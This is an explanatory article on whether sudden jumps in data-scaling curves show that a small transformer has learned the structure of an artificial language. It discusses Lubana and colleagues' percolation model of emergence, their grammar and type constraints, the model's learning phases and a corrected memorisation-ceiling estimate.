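# Sudden jumps in data-scaling curves as evidence that a language model has learned a language's underlying structure

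## What is a sudden jump in a data-scaling curve supposed to show?

A language model is a computer program that learns to continue text by training on a large amount of writing. During training, it can be tested on tasks such as unscrambling a sentence or adding two numbers. On many tests, the score rises gradually as the model sees more text. On others, it stays near the level of guessing for a long time and then rises sharply. Sometimes the scores on several seemingly unrelated tests rise sharply at about the same point. One explanation is that the model has just learned something the tests have in common, such as the grammar of the language. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) developed this explanation using an artificial language whose rules they had written. To predict when the sharp rises occur, they used percolation theory, which describes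 how random networks become connected.

### Tokens, loss and the transformer

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens: words, pieces of words or single symbols, all drawn from a fixed list. In next-token prediction, the usual training task, the model takes the tokens so far and gives every token on the list a probability of coming next. The loss measures how badly it did. For a text of N tokens it is

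L = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all tokens before it),

the average negative log-probability of the tokens that actually came. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 on that token. At a probability of one in a hundred the loss is about 4.6. Each training step takes a batch of texts, computes the loss and nudges the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, in the direction that lowers the loss.

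Most language models today are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of blocks. Each block contains attention heads and a small conventional neural network. An attention head assigns a weight to each earlier token and uses these weights to mix information from those tokens into the current token's list. The prediction at a verb can therefore depend on a subject several words back. The transformer that Lubana and colleagues trained is tiny, with two blocks, two attention heads in each, and 128 numbers per token.

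### One training run or many models

A data-scaling curve, or learning curve in older usage, plots a model's loss, or its score on a task, against the amount of data it was trained on. Researchers can draw one by training many models on different amounts of data, with one point per finished model. They can also follow a single training run and test copies of the model saved along the way, called checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, credits public sets of checkpoints such as Pythia with making systematic work of this kind possible. Checkpoints from a single run may provide information that a comparison of finished models misses. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which checkpoints from partway through training were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what a model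 would have memorised by the end of training.

The number of training steps can stand in for the amount of data only under certain conditions. Lubana and colleagues used online learning, sampling a fresh batch of 128 strings from the language at every step, so almost no string appeared twice. The model had trained on 128,000 strings after 1,000 steps and 12.8 million after the full 100,000. They also kept the step size, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, constant. Many training runs shrink the step size towards the end, so a model halfway through a long run differs from one trained in a run half as long. With a constant step size the two are equivalent, and one run yields the entire curve.

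The word "emergent" became popular in this field through the other kind of plot, which compares models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. They plotted each model as a point, with its training computation or number of parameters on the horizontal axis. They did not use dataset size as an axis because many model families were trained on the same number of examples at every model size. Their plots therefore don't show the effect of data.

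Arithmetic was one of their examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computation. Their scores rose sharply above chance at 13 billion parameters, while those of the LaMDA models did so only at 68 billion. But the points on such a plot are far apart. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, quote scores for three-digit addition alone of 1% for a model with six billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Performance rose greatly between the last two, but three points are too few to show whether it jumped or climbed steadily. Checkpoints from a single training run can be much closer together.

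Wei and colleagues warned that the threshold for an ability is not fixed, since better training data may lower it, and they found few compelling explanations for why thresholds exist. On six of the tasks, they also saw the loss improve in small models whose scores had not yet moved, which supports the objection that jumps are artefacts of the scoring method. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses their definition to introduce emergent abilities, and mentions the dispute over how suddenly these abilities appear.

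### Why this is not grokking

Another well-known kind of late jump, grokking, can look much the same on a plot. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, which is arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. They trained it on half of all possible equations and tested it on the rest. The model answered the training equations almost perfectly before step 1,000. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the test equations until step 100,000, and came close to perfect on them only near step one million.

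The training set in that experiment held fewer than 5,000 equations. Power and colleagues used a batch size of 512 for most of their runs, at which a million steps would go through the same equations about 100,000 times. The horizontal axis of a grokking plot therefore measures repeated training on a fixed amount of data. In online learning, every batch is new, so the model has no fixed set to fit first. Lubana and colleagues infer that explanations of grokking that involve a stage of perfect memorisation are unlikely to account for the jumps in their own experiments.

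That seems right for whole sentences but is less clear for parts of sentences. The same noun and description can appear together in many otherwise new sentences, so a model can memorise pairs of words even if it never sees a sentence twice. Lubana and colleagues describe one of the later changes in their model as a shift from memorising to generalising.

### A definition with three parts

Lubana and colleagues think that researchers have used "emergence" for several different things because nobody had properly defined it. Under their definition, a capability is emergent as data, computation or model size grows if:

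- performance improves discontinuously on a task that requires the capability;
- several tasks show such an improvement simultaneously;
- the model learns regularities in the process that generates the data, and the jump in the capability correlates directly with the learning of those regularities.

Wei and colleagues would accept a sharp gain on one task as enough, provided it appears with scale. Such a gain could have many causes, some peculiar to the task. If several tasks improve together, they probably share something, and under the remaining condition, whoever makes the claim must say what it is. Lubana and colleagues give the example of in-context learning, a model's ability to use material earlier in its input. Earlier text narrows down what comes next, and a model that has learned this regularity should do better at many tasks. Syntax is another example, since it helps with every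 task that calls for coherent sentences.

Lubana and colleagues deliberately define "regularity" informally, as something that makes other tasks easier for a model that has learned it. This definition is loose enough to invite a circular argument, in which a researcher looks at which tasks jumped, guesses what they have in common, and then cites the jump as proof that the model learned it. Measuring the regularity separately avoids this problem. Lubana and colleagues suggest using the tasks that jumped only to form a hypothesis, then building a test of the supposed regularity itself and using that test to predict when performance will jump in an independent training run.

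### The order parameter

Their name for such a test, "order parameter", comes from physics, where it means a measurement chosen to show whether a particular structure has formed in a material. Density is a good way to tell a liquid from a gas but a poor way to tell it from a crystal, because the molecules in both the liquid and the crystal are packed closely together. Freezing changes how the molecules are arranged. Sethna (1992), in *Order Parameters, Broken Symmetry, and Topology*, explains the difference by rotation. Water looks the same on average after a turn through any angle, while a flat, idealised sheet of ice looks the same only after turns through multiples of 60 degrees.

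We can use the positions of a vast number of molecules to compute a single number that shows whether they form a crystal. We draw a line from each molecule to each of its neighbours, measure the angle θ of every line, and average e^(6iθ), which is an arrow of length one pointing in the direction 6θ. In a hexagonal crystal, the angles differ by multiples of 60 degrees, so the values of 6θ differ by whole turns. All the arrows therefore point the same way, and their average has length one. In a liquid, the arrows point in every direction and nearly cancel, so their average is close to zero.

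For the artificial language, Lubana and colleagues use grammaticality in this role, meaning whether a sentence the model generates can be derived from the rules of the grammar. A second measurement, the type check, covers the rules about which words may go together. In their analogy, a model that acquires one capability and then another is like a gas that condenses and then freezes, and each change needs its own measurement.

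Choosing what to measure is harder than the example of ice suggests. Sethna notes that physicists took many years to find the order parameter for superconductors, even with the idea of broken symmetry to guide them. Researchers studying language models have no comparable guide. If they use an artificial language, they at least know every rule the model could have learned, whereas nobody knows every rule of English.

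### "Nonlinear" or "discontinuous"?

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) required "nonlinear" improvement in its preprint's definition of emergence, but changed the word to "discontinuous" in the 2025 version for the machine-learning conference ICLR.

Neither "nonlinear" nor "discontinuous" is quite right if taken literally. "Nonlinear" is too broad, because almost any score has to flatten out as it nears 100%, and a line that is straight when plotted against training steps bends when plotted against their logarithm. "Discontinuous" is too strict, because nobody can observe a true break in a curve measured at a limited number of steps. Lubana and colleagues describe one of the three changes they report in their own model as a "change of slope". The percolation model doesn't predict a break either, since its largest cluster of linked nodes grows continuously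 from nothing once the network has enough links.

Physicists use the term "phase transition" for both abrupt and continuous changes. Freezing is abrupt, but a magnet loses its magnetisation continuously as it warms towards a critical temperature, which *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2026) puts at around 450 °C for a fridge magnet. A usable standard for training curves probably lies between the two. *Defining emergence* (Cho) proposes a definition that, in its basic form, looks for a point where the score changes faster, by some minimum margin, than it does anywhere outside a small neighbourhood of that point. Cho calls this "subjective" because somebody has to choose the margin, the neighbourhood and what to plot on each axis.

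The conference version also makes a less visible edit that may matter more. In the preprint's definition, the structure that the model acquires had to be "instrumental" to learning the capability. The conference version drops this and keeps only the correlation, yet Lubana and colleagues still claim there that learning such regularities leads to the sudden gains. A capability can therefore satisfy the definition even if the causal claim is false, for instance if some third change in the network improves both grammar and task scores. To support the causal claim, one has to alter a rule of the language and check whether the jump moves as expected.

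### The objection from complexity science

Krakauer and two colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems, object to how the field uses the word "emergence". They hold that emergence occurs when a system reorganises so that a shorter description is enough to predict it. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from quantities such as pressure and total mass, without following individual molecules. Emergence in this sense doesn't require an abrupt change, and an abrupt change isn't enough to establish it. A computer program that works only once its last loop is in place also improves abruptly, and nobody would call that emergence. By Krakauer and colleagues' count, most of the hundred or so papers covered in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Leonardo Berti and colleagues, equate emergence with the abrupt appearance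 of an ability.

They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- adding more components produces a new internal organisation;
- the system passes through a rapid change, such as a phase transition, into an organisation that permits a new description;
- the system makes use of compressed internal representations;
- it finds new basic elements in which to encode regularities;
- abilities gained on one task carry over to others.

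Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish "knowledge-out" from "knowledge-in" emergence. In knowledge-out emergence, complex structure arises from simple parts under simple rules, as when silicon and oxygen atoms form quartz. Knowledge-in systems, such as language models, extract their structure from a complicated environment, which for a language model is an enormous body of text. A new ability in such a system may be only what training put in, one parameter at a time. Krakauer and colleagues hold that outward behaviour cannot establish that such a system has entered a new phase, and that doing so requires looking inside the network.

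The three-part definition meets some of these conditions. It ties a jump to a specific regularity, so a jump in a benchmark score is not enough, and its requirement that several tasks improve together comes close to the condition about abilities carrying over. But it still requires abruptness, which Krakauer and colleagues consider irrelevant, and it does not require evidence from inside the network. Grammaticality and the type check both score what the model writes, so they can show that its output follows a rule but not that the network contains a compact representation of that rule. Lubana and colleagues do have some internal evidence, because the weights in the attention heads come to reflect the grammatical structure of sentences at about the time grammaticality rises. This is suggestive, but a pattern in the weights does not by itself establish that the output depends on it.

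Some writers on complex systems are less strict. Rizi compares the abilities that language models gain with scale to temperature, which has no meaning for a single particle and is well defined only for very many. Even Krakauer and colleagues allow that a language model might qualify. They cite a possible example from a 2023 study by Angelica Chen and colleagues of how a model learns syntax, in which a sharp fall in the loss coincided with the appearance of a new syntactic structure inside the network.

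## How is a test language with known rules built?

To find out when a model learns a particular rule, researchers need to score it on that rule separately from everything else in the text. Natural languages make this difficult. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) points out that two languages with different word orders also differ in vocabulary and in the source and amount of available text. Any of these differences could explain why a model learns one language faster than the other.

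Artificial languages remove most of these differences. In *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026) built 32 languages from the same words by switching five settings, such as whether adjectives come before or after the noun. They describe two ways to make such a language. Researchers can rewrite real text by a rule, which keeps much of its richness but also its irregularities, and can add errors. They can also write a grammar and generate all the text from it, which gives them better control but may leave out much of what natural languages contain. Lubana and colleagues wrote a grammar and invented its words too.

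Small grammars also make experiments cheap, as Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, note. And because the experimenter knows the probability of every sentence, the lowest possible loss is known too. If P is the true distribution of sentences and Q is the model's, the average loss on a sentence is

L = H(P) + D(P‖Q).

H(P), the entropy of the language, is the loss that a perfect model would still have, because text in the language is partly random. D(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss due to the model's errors. For English, nobody knows how much of a given loss comes from each.

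### Building a sentence by replacement

A context-free grammar builds sentences by repeated replacement. It has terminals, which can appear in a finished sentence, and non-terminals, which are placeholders. Each production rule specifies a sequence of symbols that can replace one non-terminal. The process begins with a start symbol and ends when no non-terminals remain. "Context-free" means that a rule applies regardless of the symbols around the non-terminal. In a probabilistic context-free grammar, each rule also has a probability, and the probabilities of the rules for each non-terminal add up to one.

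Noam Chomsky introduced these grammars in the 1950s to describe human language, and they cover the vast majority of its syntax. Swiss German has a well-known exception, which El-Naggar and colleagues illustrate with the word order "We Hans the house helped paint". Here "Hans" belongs with "helped" and "the house" with "paint", so the links between nouns and verbs cross. The language that Lubana and colleagues built has nothing of this kind. These are its rules, with plain names in place of their abbreviations:

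| Placeholder | Possible replacements, with probabilities |
|---|---|
| sentence | subject phrase + verb phrase (1.0) |
| subject phrase | subject group (0.8), or subject phrase + conjunction + subject phrase (0.2) |
| verb phrase | linking verb + description (0.4), or verb + preposition + object phrase (0.4), or verb phrase + conjunction + verb phrase (0.2) |
| object phrase | object group (0.7), or object group + conjunction + object phrase (0.3) |
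| subject group | adjective + subject (0.8), or subject alone (0.2) |
| object group | adjective + object (0.8), or object alone (0.2) |
| description | adjective + descriptor (0.8), or descriptor alone (0.2) |

A descriptor is a word for a descriptive property, like "large" in "the fire was large". The linking verb, here "was", connects the descriptor to the subject.

One sentence takes five replacements:

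1. The sentence becomes a subject phrase and a verb phrase (probability 1.0).
2. The subject phrase becomes a subject group (0.8).
3. The subject group becomes an adjective and a subject (0.8).
4. The verb phrase becomes a linking verb and a description (0.4).
5. The description becomes an adjective and a descriptor (0.8).

The result is the string "adjective, subject, linking verb, adjective, descriptor". Its probability is the product of the rule probabilities, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.205, so about one sentence in five has this shape. Other sentences can be much longer, because a subject phrase or verb phrase can expand into two phrases of the same kind. Lubana and colleagues cap the length at 75 tokens.

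The printed rules seem to be incomplete. No rule produces an adverb, although adverbs are listed as terminals and appear in the example sentences. The rules also never use the listed placeholder for the verb, so the missing rule probably replaced that placeholder with a verb, optionally preceded by an adverb.

At this stage, the output is only a string of parts of speech. Most grammars of this type produce words directly, but Lubana and colleagues choose the words in a separate step so that they can apply a second set of rules to that choice.

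### Rules about which words go together

Grammar allows "Tall telephone slowly walked to short building", an example from Lubana and colleagues, even though telephones don't walk. Linguists call the limits that rule out such sentences in natural languages selectional restrictions. The artificial language has type constraints instead, which form a bipartite graph, a network with two groups of nodes in which every link runs from one group to the other. One group holds the entities and the other holds the properties, and a link means that the property may be applied to the entity.

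The standard version has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided evenly among 10 concept classes that do not overlap, so each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties. In principle, every property in a class is valid for every entity in it, just as any human might be tall or right-handed. But Lubana and colleagues link each entity to a random 15% of the properties in its class, about 270, and the training sentences use only these links. The model can therefore encounter at most about 243,000 of the language's 1.62 million valid entity-property pairs.

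The training text doesn't label the classes, so the model can learn them only from which words appear together. Two entities in the same class share about 40 linked properties on average (15% of 15% of 1,800), while entities in different classes share none.

The language has only 200 verbs, so nearly all the properties are descriptive. The relative properties, which define the verbs, are directional. They determine which entities can perform an action and which can have it done to them.

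A program replaces each part of speech in a string with a word, working in a fixed order. If the string contains a verb, the program picks one at random, then picks objects that can receive the action, then subjects that can perform it. For a descriptor, it uses the sentence's structure to find the entity being described, then draws one of the properties linked to that entity. Adjectives come from one small set before an entity and from another before a descriptor, with no other restriction. Adverbs, linking verbs, prepositions and conjunctions are chosen freely.

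The five-part string derived above can be filled in this way to give `eAdj19 subj5 has pAdj7 descriptor1496`. The words are numbered labels, and each is a single token. A model can't use any knowledge of English and has to learn from the sentences alone that `subj5` is a subject.

Replacing `descriptor1496` with a descriptor from another class leaves the sentence grammatical but breaks the type constraints. Shuffling the original words makes the sentence ungrammatical, though the words still belong together. Lubana and colleagues test the model by comparing the probability it gives to both kinds of damaged sentence with the probability it gives to intact ones. Some of the intact sentences use only linked pairs, while others use any valid pair from the same class, including pairs that never occur in training.

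They call the language "context-sensitive" because the choice of one word depends on others, a looser use of the term than in formal language theory. Because the vocabulary is finite and sentence length is capped, the language contains a finite number of sentences, and a context-free grammar could in principle list them all. That grammar would be extremely large, however, and a separate graph is much easier to change.

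The numbers in this graph can also be used to calculate how each regularity should affect the loss. A model that has learned only that the next word is a descriptor has to spread its probability over about 18,000 words, so its loss on that token is ln 18,000 ≈ 9.8. If it has also learned the entity's class, 1,800 candidates remain and the loss falls to about 7.5. If it has learned which 270 properties are linked to the entity, the loss is about 5.6.

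Lubana and colleagues use all valid pairs in most of their evaluations, whether or not the pairs occur in training. But a model achieves the lowest training loss by memorising the 270 links and giving the other 1,530 valid properties no probability. The training objective therefore does not directly reward accepting valid but unseen pairs, so this ability has to come from some regularity the model picks up during training. The percolation model is an attempt to explain how this happens.

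### Three tasks and their scores

Lubana and colleagues turn the sentences into training examples for three tasks. In free generation (80% of the examples), the model receives no words and has to produce a valid sentence. In unscrambling (10%), it receives the words of a sentence in random order and has to restore the original. In conditional generation (10%), it receives a few words, such as "man" and "walked", and has to write a valid sentence that contains them.

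The model learns all three tasks through next-token prediction, but after 1,000 steps it has trained on about 102,400 examples of free generation and only 12,800 of each of the other two. A plot against total training steps doesn't show this difference.

**Grammaticality** is 1 if the grammar can derive the generated sentence and 0 if it cannot. A standard parser checks this by searching for a derivation. The reported score, like the others, is the average over 1,000 strings.

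The type check extracts the subjects, objects and properties from a sentence and looks up whether they may appear together. The descriptive version compares entities with descriptors, and the relative version compares subjects, verbs and objects. A third version multiplies all the checks together, including those for adjectives and adverbs, so a single violation brings the score to zero. A random descriptor has a one in ten chance of coming from the right class, so guessing scores about 10% on the descriptive version.

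In free generation, the model chooses both the entity and the descriptor, so it could pass the type check by sticking to pairs it had seen, without having learned anything about classes. Lubana and colleagues also use a score that is harder to satisfy this way. They remove the final descriptor from a descriptive sentence in the language, record the probability that the model gives to the missing word, and average this over many sentences. The values are necessarily small, since a model that spreads its probability evenly over all 1,800 properties of the right class gives each one about 0.0006.

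**Exact match** is the stricter score for unscrambling. If the original sentence y has l tokens and the model's answer is f(x), the score is

∏ 1(yᵢ = f(x)ᵢ),

where 1(…) equals 1 if the two tokens in position i agree and 0 if they don't. One wrong token makes the whole product zero. **Per-token accuracy** replaces the product with an average,

(1/l) Σ 1(yᵢ = f(x)ᵢ),

and so gives partial credit. Suppose that the original is "tall man slowly walked to small library" and the model swaps "tall" and "small". Exact match is 0, while per-token accuracy is 5/7, or about 0.71.

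In the artificial language, the swapped sentence is as valid as the original, because the adjective before an entity doesn't depend on which entity it is. The scrambled words don't show which adjective came first. Even a model that knew every rule would have to guess, so it couldn't be expected to reach 100% exact match on sentences like this one, and a low score doesn't always mean that the model has failed to learn the language.

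**Conditions satisfied** is the score for conditional generation. If the model receives m words, the score is the fraction of them that appear in its answer:

(1/m) Σ 1(vᵢ appears in f(x)).

Conditions satisfied is a weak test, because word order and the type constraints don't affect it. A model that just copied out the words it was given would score 100%. Lubana and colleagues also check whether the answers are grammatical and obey the type constraints, and a rise in conditions satisfied means little without those checks.

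For unscrambling, Lubana and colleagues also report separate results for descriptive sentences, which describe a property of an entity, and relative sentences, which connect a subject and an object through a verb. They sort the sentences by length instead of checking each one. They count sentences of at most six tokens as descriptive, which is correct for about 94% of them, and sentences of seven to nine tokens as relative, which is correct for about 85%. The mislabelled sentences could blur a difference between the two curves.

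The cut-off at six also makes little sense under the printed rules, which give a sentence with one subject, one verb and one object only four to six words. It makes much more sense if most verbs come with an adverb and the count includes the marker that ends each string. Counting the marker would also fit the minimum length of four tokens that Lubana and colleagues report, since the shortest sentence the rules allow has three words.

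### The model and its training

The two-block transformer described earlier is built on nanoGPT, a compact public implementation of the GPT design. By a rough count, assuming nanoGPT's usual proportions, the two blocks contain about 400,000 parameters. The table that stores 128 numbers for each token is much larger, at about 2.4 million parameters, because the vocabulary has so many descriptors, so adding properties to the language also adds parameters to the model.

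Lubana and colleagues train the model with Adam, a standard method that scales each parameter's update according to its recent gradients. The step size is 0.001 throughout. A weight decay of 0.0001 pulls the parameters slightly towards zero, and a limit on the size of the gradient prevents an unusual batch from causing a very large update. The reported curves are averages over three seeds unless stated otherwise. Some runs ended early because of computer problems, including power cuts.

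Some experiments with artificial languages repeat a fixed dataset instead of using online learning. El-Naggar and colleagues trained their models on the same 70,000 sentences for about 18 passes on average.

Lubana and colleagues also train models on altered versions of the language with the same grammar. They vary the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800 in steps of 1,600, and repeat the experiments with 1,800 entities or with only two classes. Most of these checks cover only free generation and unscrambling, because testing conditional generation lengthens a run from about 12 hours to about four days. They report conditional generation results for the standard language and one other version, which has 27,600 properties.

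## What happens as a small transformer learns this language?

The model that Lubana and colleagues trained learns the rules of their language in stages. It first writes grammatical sentences, then gives verbs suitable subjects and objects, and much later begins to choose suitable descriptions. Lubana and colleagues call these stages phases and compare the timing of each with the model's scores on unscrambling and conditional generation.

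### Grammar in the first thousand steps

Within about 100 steps, or 12,800 strings, the model begins to write grammatical sentences in free generation. Grammaticality then rises quickly and first peaks at about step 1,000. From then on, roughly 90 to 95% of the model's sentences are grammatical.

A model could also reach this score by writing the same short sentence every time. Lubana and colleagues therefore measured how long the model's sentences are and how many levels of replacement it takes to derive them. Both measurements fall within the range of the language, whose sentences average about ten tokens and take about five levels to derive.

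A high score doesn't require the whole vocabulary, though, because in free generation the model can avoid words it hasn't seen in training. Under the printed rules, a sentence contains two-thirds of a descriptor on average. The first 12,800 sentences therefore contain about 8,500 descriptors, while the language has nearly 18,000 different ones.

Per-token accuracy on unscrambling starts to rise at the same time as grammaticality, but the model still does poorly on the task as a whole. Both results make sense if the model has learned the order of the parts of speech but can't yet use the scrambled words. The language has only two linking verbs, so a model that ignores the input but puts a linking verb in the right place will pick the correct one about half the time, though it would almost never guess the right subject.

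### Verbs with their subjects and objects

At about 1,000 steps, the score for relative type constraints jumps from almost zero to almost perfect. Grammaticality reaches its first peak at the same point, and the loss falls on all three tasks, most sharply in free generation. The descriptive type check rises only to slightly above its 10% chance level.

Lubana and colleagues take this timing to mean that the model learns the next rule as soon as it has learned the first. Part of the coincidence may come from how they score sentences. The type check has to find a subject, a verb and an object before it can compare them, and many ungrammatical sentences won't have all three in recognisable places. This would explain why the relative score can't rise before grammaticality does, but not why it stays low for hundreds of steps after grammatical sentences first appear.

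The model may learn verbs before descriptions because it sees each verb far more often. Verbs and descriptors are equally common in the sentences, but the language has only 200 verbs and many more descriptors. After 1,000 steps, the model has seen each verb about 430 times and each descriptor about five times. It takes another 9,000 steps to see each descriptor 50 times.

Shortly after the relative type constraints appear, scores on unscrambling and conditional generation also jump, on every measure that Lubana and colleagues report for these tasks. They describe the delay as slight but don't give it in steps. Relative sentences account for nearly all the improvement in unscrambling. Lubana and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to use the grammar and the relative type constraints to solve both tasks.

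The example sentences, such as `eAdj16 subj102 adv9 verb64 in eAdj1 obj41`, pose a problem for this explanation. Subjects and objects are different words in this language, so the grammar alone determines the position of everything except the two adjectives. A model can put `subj102` and `verb64` in order without learning whether that subject can perform that verb. The type constraints could help with longer sentences, in which several verbs must be matched to several objects, but Lubana and colleagues count only sentences of seven to nine tokens as relative.

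Unscrambling and conditional generation also both require the model to copy words from its input, which free generation doesn't. If the model learned to copy soon after step 1,000, both tasks would improve together whether or not the type constraints helped, so the timing fits either explanation.

### Descriptions after about ten thousand steps

The descriptive type check stays low until about step 10,000, by which time the model has trained on 1.28 million strings. It then climbs, eventually reaching 30 to 35%. Lubana and colleagues call the start of this climb a sudden change of slope. The relative score, by contrast, jumps almost from the bottom of its range to the top.

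They describe the growth as roughly proportional to the logarithm of the amount of data. If so, a rise from 15% at step 10,000 to about 33% at step 100,000 would add about five percentage points each time the data doubled. But in the captions to their additional plots, they describe the growth as a straight line on log-log axes, which would make it a power law. The two are hard to tell apart over a single tenfold increase in data.

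The timing of the bend is also approximate. Lubana and colleagues put it on the order of 10,000 steps in their main account. Some of their loss curves, for languages with different numbers of properties, have a second change of slope between 1,000 and 7,000 steps on the unscrambling and conditional generation tasks.

The scores on those two tasks start to climb again shortly after the score on the descriptive type check does, also roughly following the logarithm of the data. Their losses fall at the same point, but so little that Lubana and colleagues enlarge that part of the plot to show it. This time, the improvement in unscrambling comes from descriptive sentences.

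The type constraints are an even less obvious explanation here than for relative sentences. In `eAdj19 subj5 has pAdj7 descriptor1496`, every word is a different part of speech, and the grammar allows only one order. A model that recognised all five words could unscramble the sentence without having learned whether the description suits the subject. The model may simply need more examples before it can recognise and copy thousands of rare descriptors. Lubana and colleagues expect learning the type constraints to help by narrowing down the possible next words, and it could do so if the model still copied unreliably. But the delay in learning to unscramble descriptive sentences is not, on its own, evidence that the model needed to learn those constraints first.

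The phases occur in a fairly consistent order within this family of languages. The timing of the changes differs little across the three seeds, and the same sequence appears when Lubana and colleagues double the number of entities to 1,800. The sequence is less prominent with two classes instead of ten, which is unsurprising because a random descriptor then has a 50% chance of being valid.

Other languages may not produce separate phases at all. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, trained transformers on grammars with random production rules and varied how sparse those rules were. With dense grammars, the model learned to predict a token from its sibling, the token next to it in the derivation, after a number of training steps proportional to V, the number of symbols. Learning to use the full context took a number of steps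 proportional to V³, so the plateau between the two stages widens as V grows. With a sparse grammar, the loss fell in a single stage. The long wait before the model learns about descriptions may therefore depend on the make-up of this particular language.

### Which sentences become more probable

Lubana and colleagues also tracked the probability that the model gave to intact and damaged sentences during training, in four groups:

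| Test sentences | While the model learns the grammar | When it learns the type constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, using only linked pairs | More probable | Suddenly more probable |
| Valid, using any pair from the same class | More probable | Suddenly more probable |
| Grammatical, but breaking the type constraints | More probable | Much less probable |
| Scrambled | Still improbable | Still improbable, with a further sharp fall later in training |

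The third group, sentences that break the type constraints, is the most informative. In the early steps, these sentences become more probable along with the valid ones, because the model is learning which part of speech comes next and does not yet distinguish suitable words from unsuitable ones. When it learns the distinction, their probability drops sharply. This reversal is good evidence that the model has learned something about the rules themselves, because a general improvement in predicting common words would not produce it.

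It is weaker evidence about descriptions in particular. The four groups don't separate mismatched verbs from mismatched descriptors, and the split is sudden, which is more like the jump in relative type constraints than the slow climb in descriptive ones.

A much smaller model also learns broad categories before finer ones. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) used a transformer with one layer, one attention head and four numbers per token. Their language has four categories of 40 words, which always appear in the same order. They split some of the categories into halves and then quarters, so that ten particular words in the third category can precede only ten particular words in the fourth.

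In one run, the model had separated the broad categories by step 24,000, the halves by step 69,000 and the quarters by step 134,000. Wang and two colleagues also gave a model at step 15,000 an opening that only ten words could correctly complete. The model ranked all 40 words of the final category at the top, with the ten correct ones mixed among the rest. It had never seen the other 30 follow that opening, yet it ranked some of them above words it had seen there. One hundred models with different seeds showed the same order of learning, on average, when tested on strings absent from their training data.

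### What the attention heads look at

The attention maps provide evidence from inside the network. To make them, Lubana and colleagues filled one descriptive and one relative sentence structure with 100 different sets of words each. Every 1,000 training steps, they recorded how much weight each token gave to earlier tokens, then averaged the results.

At the start of training, the weights show no clear pattern. By step 1,000, they are concentrated on a few tokens, and Lubana and colleagues report that this pattern reflects the structure of the sentence. Since nothing was recorded between steps 0 and 1,000, the maps can't show whether the pattern formed as the first grammatical sentences appeared or several hundred steps later.

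In relative sentences, the attention pattern has largely settled by about step 5,000 and then becomes sharper. Objects give a large weight to the verb, the verb gives weight to the adverb before it, and the adverb gives almost all of its weight to the subject. Information about the subject could therefore reach the verb through the adverb's position. Lubana and colleagues suggest that this route might be enough for the model to match verbs with subjects, but they didn't test this by disabling the route and checking whether the matches got worse.

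The model takes longer to learn descriptive sentences. It chooses the descriptor at the end of the sentence, and it needs information about the subject at that point to choose a suitable one. The attention weight from the linking verb and the descriptor to the subject is small until about step 30,000, then increases substantially. Lubana and colleagues connect this increase with the improvement in the model's scores, but the score on the descriptive type check starts to rise at around step 10,000. The increase in attention therefore comes too late to explain why the rise began, though it may help explain why the score keeps rising. Early in the rise, the model must have either had another source of information about the subject or managed with the small attention weight already there.

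### Could the model be repeating remembered pairs?

Lubana and colleagues believe that the model mostly memorises pairs of entities and descriptors before step 10,000, and begins to generalise to unseen pairs after it. Their argument is that a model relying on memory alone could not score 30 to 35% on the descriptive type check. They estimate the best score such a memoriser could achieve as

accuracy = 0.1 + f × max(1, 0.25·B·t·|C| / (|E|·|K|·R·f)).

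Here f is the fraction of valid pairs that can occur in training (0.15), B is the batch size (128) and t is the number of steps. There are |C| = 10 classes, |E| = 900 entities and |K| = 18,000 properties. The 0.25 is the assumed share of sentences that are descriptive, and R is the number of times the model must see a pair to remember it. The 0.1 at the front is the chance of guessing correctly.

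The fraction inside the brackets is the number of pair sightings the model has had divided by the number it needs to remember every pair. By step 10,000, the model has seen 0.25 × 128 × 10,000 = 320,000 descriptive sentences. There are 243,000 linked pairs, so if R is 4, the model needs 972,000 sightings. It has had about a third of them, so it should remember about a third of the pairs.

The word "max" in the formula must be a mistake for "min". With "max", the memoriser would score 0.25 at step 10,000, although Lubana and colleagues give 0.15. Its score would also pass 100% after about 182,000 steps. With "min", the calculation gives

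0.1 + 0.15 × 0.33 ≈ 0.15,

which agrees with their figure. The fraction reaches 1 at about step 30,000, when the memoriser has learned every pair in the training data, and the score can then go no higher than 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25. Strictly, guessing can help only with the 85% of valid pairs that the memoriser has not learned, which lowers the ceiling to about 0.235.

Lubana and colleagues give 15% as a memoriser's expected score at the end of the plateau and 20% as the best case. The formula gives 20% if two sightings are enough. If one is enough, the memoriser has already reached 25% by step 10,000. The estimate also depends on the assumed share of descriptive sentences. The printed grammar implies about 850,000 descriptors in the first 1.28 million strings, which raises the estimate from 15% to about 23% if four sightings are needed. The observed score of 15% matches the prediction but only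 weakly supports memorisation, because other reasonable assumptions give a different prediction.

The corrected ceiling is more useful because it doesn't depend on how quickly the model memorises. A final score of 30 to 35% is modestly but clearly above 25%. But the ceiling applies only if the test pairs are drawn evenly from all the valid ones, so that 85% of them never occur in training. It doesn't apply to free generation, where a memoriser can stick to pairs it remembers.

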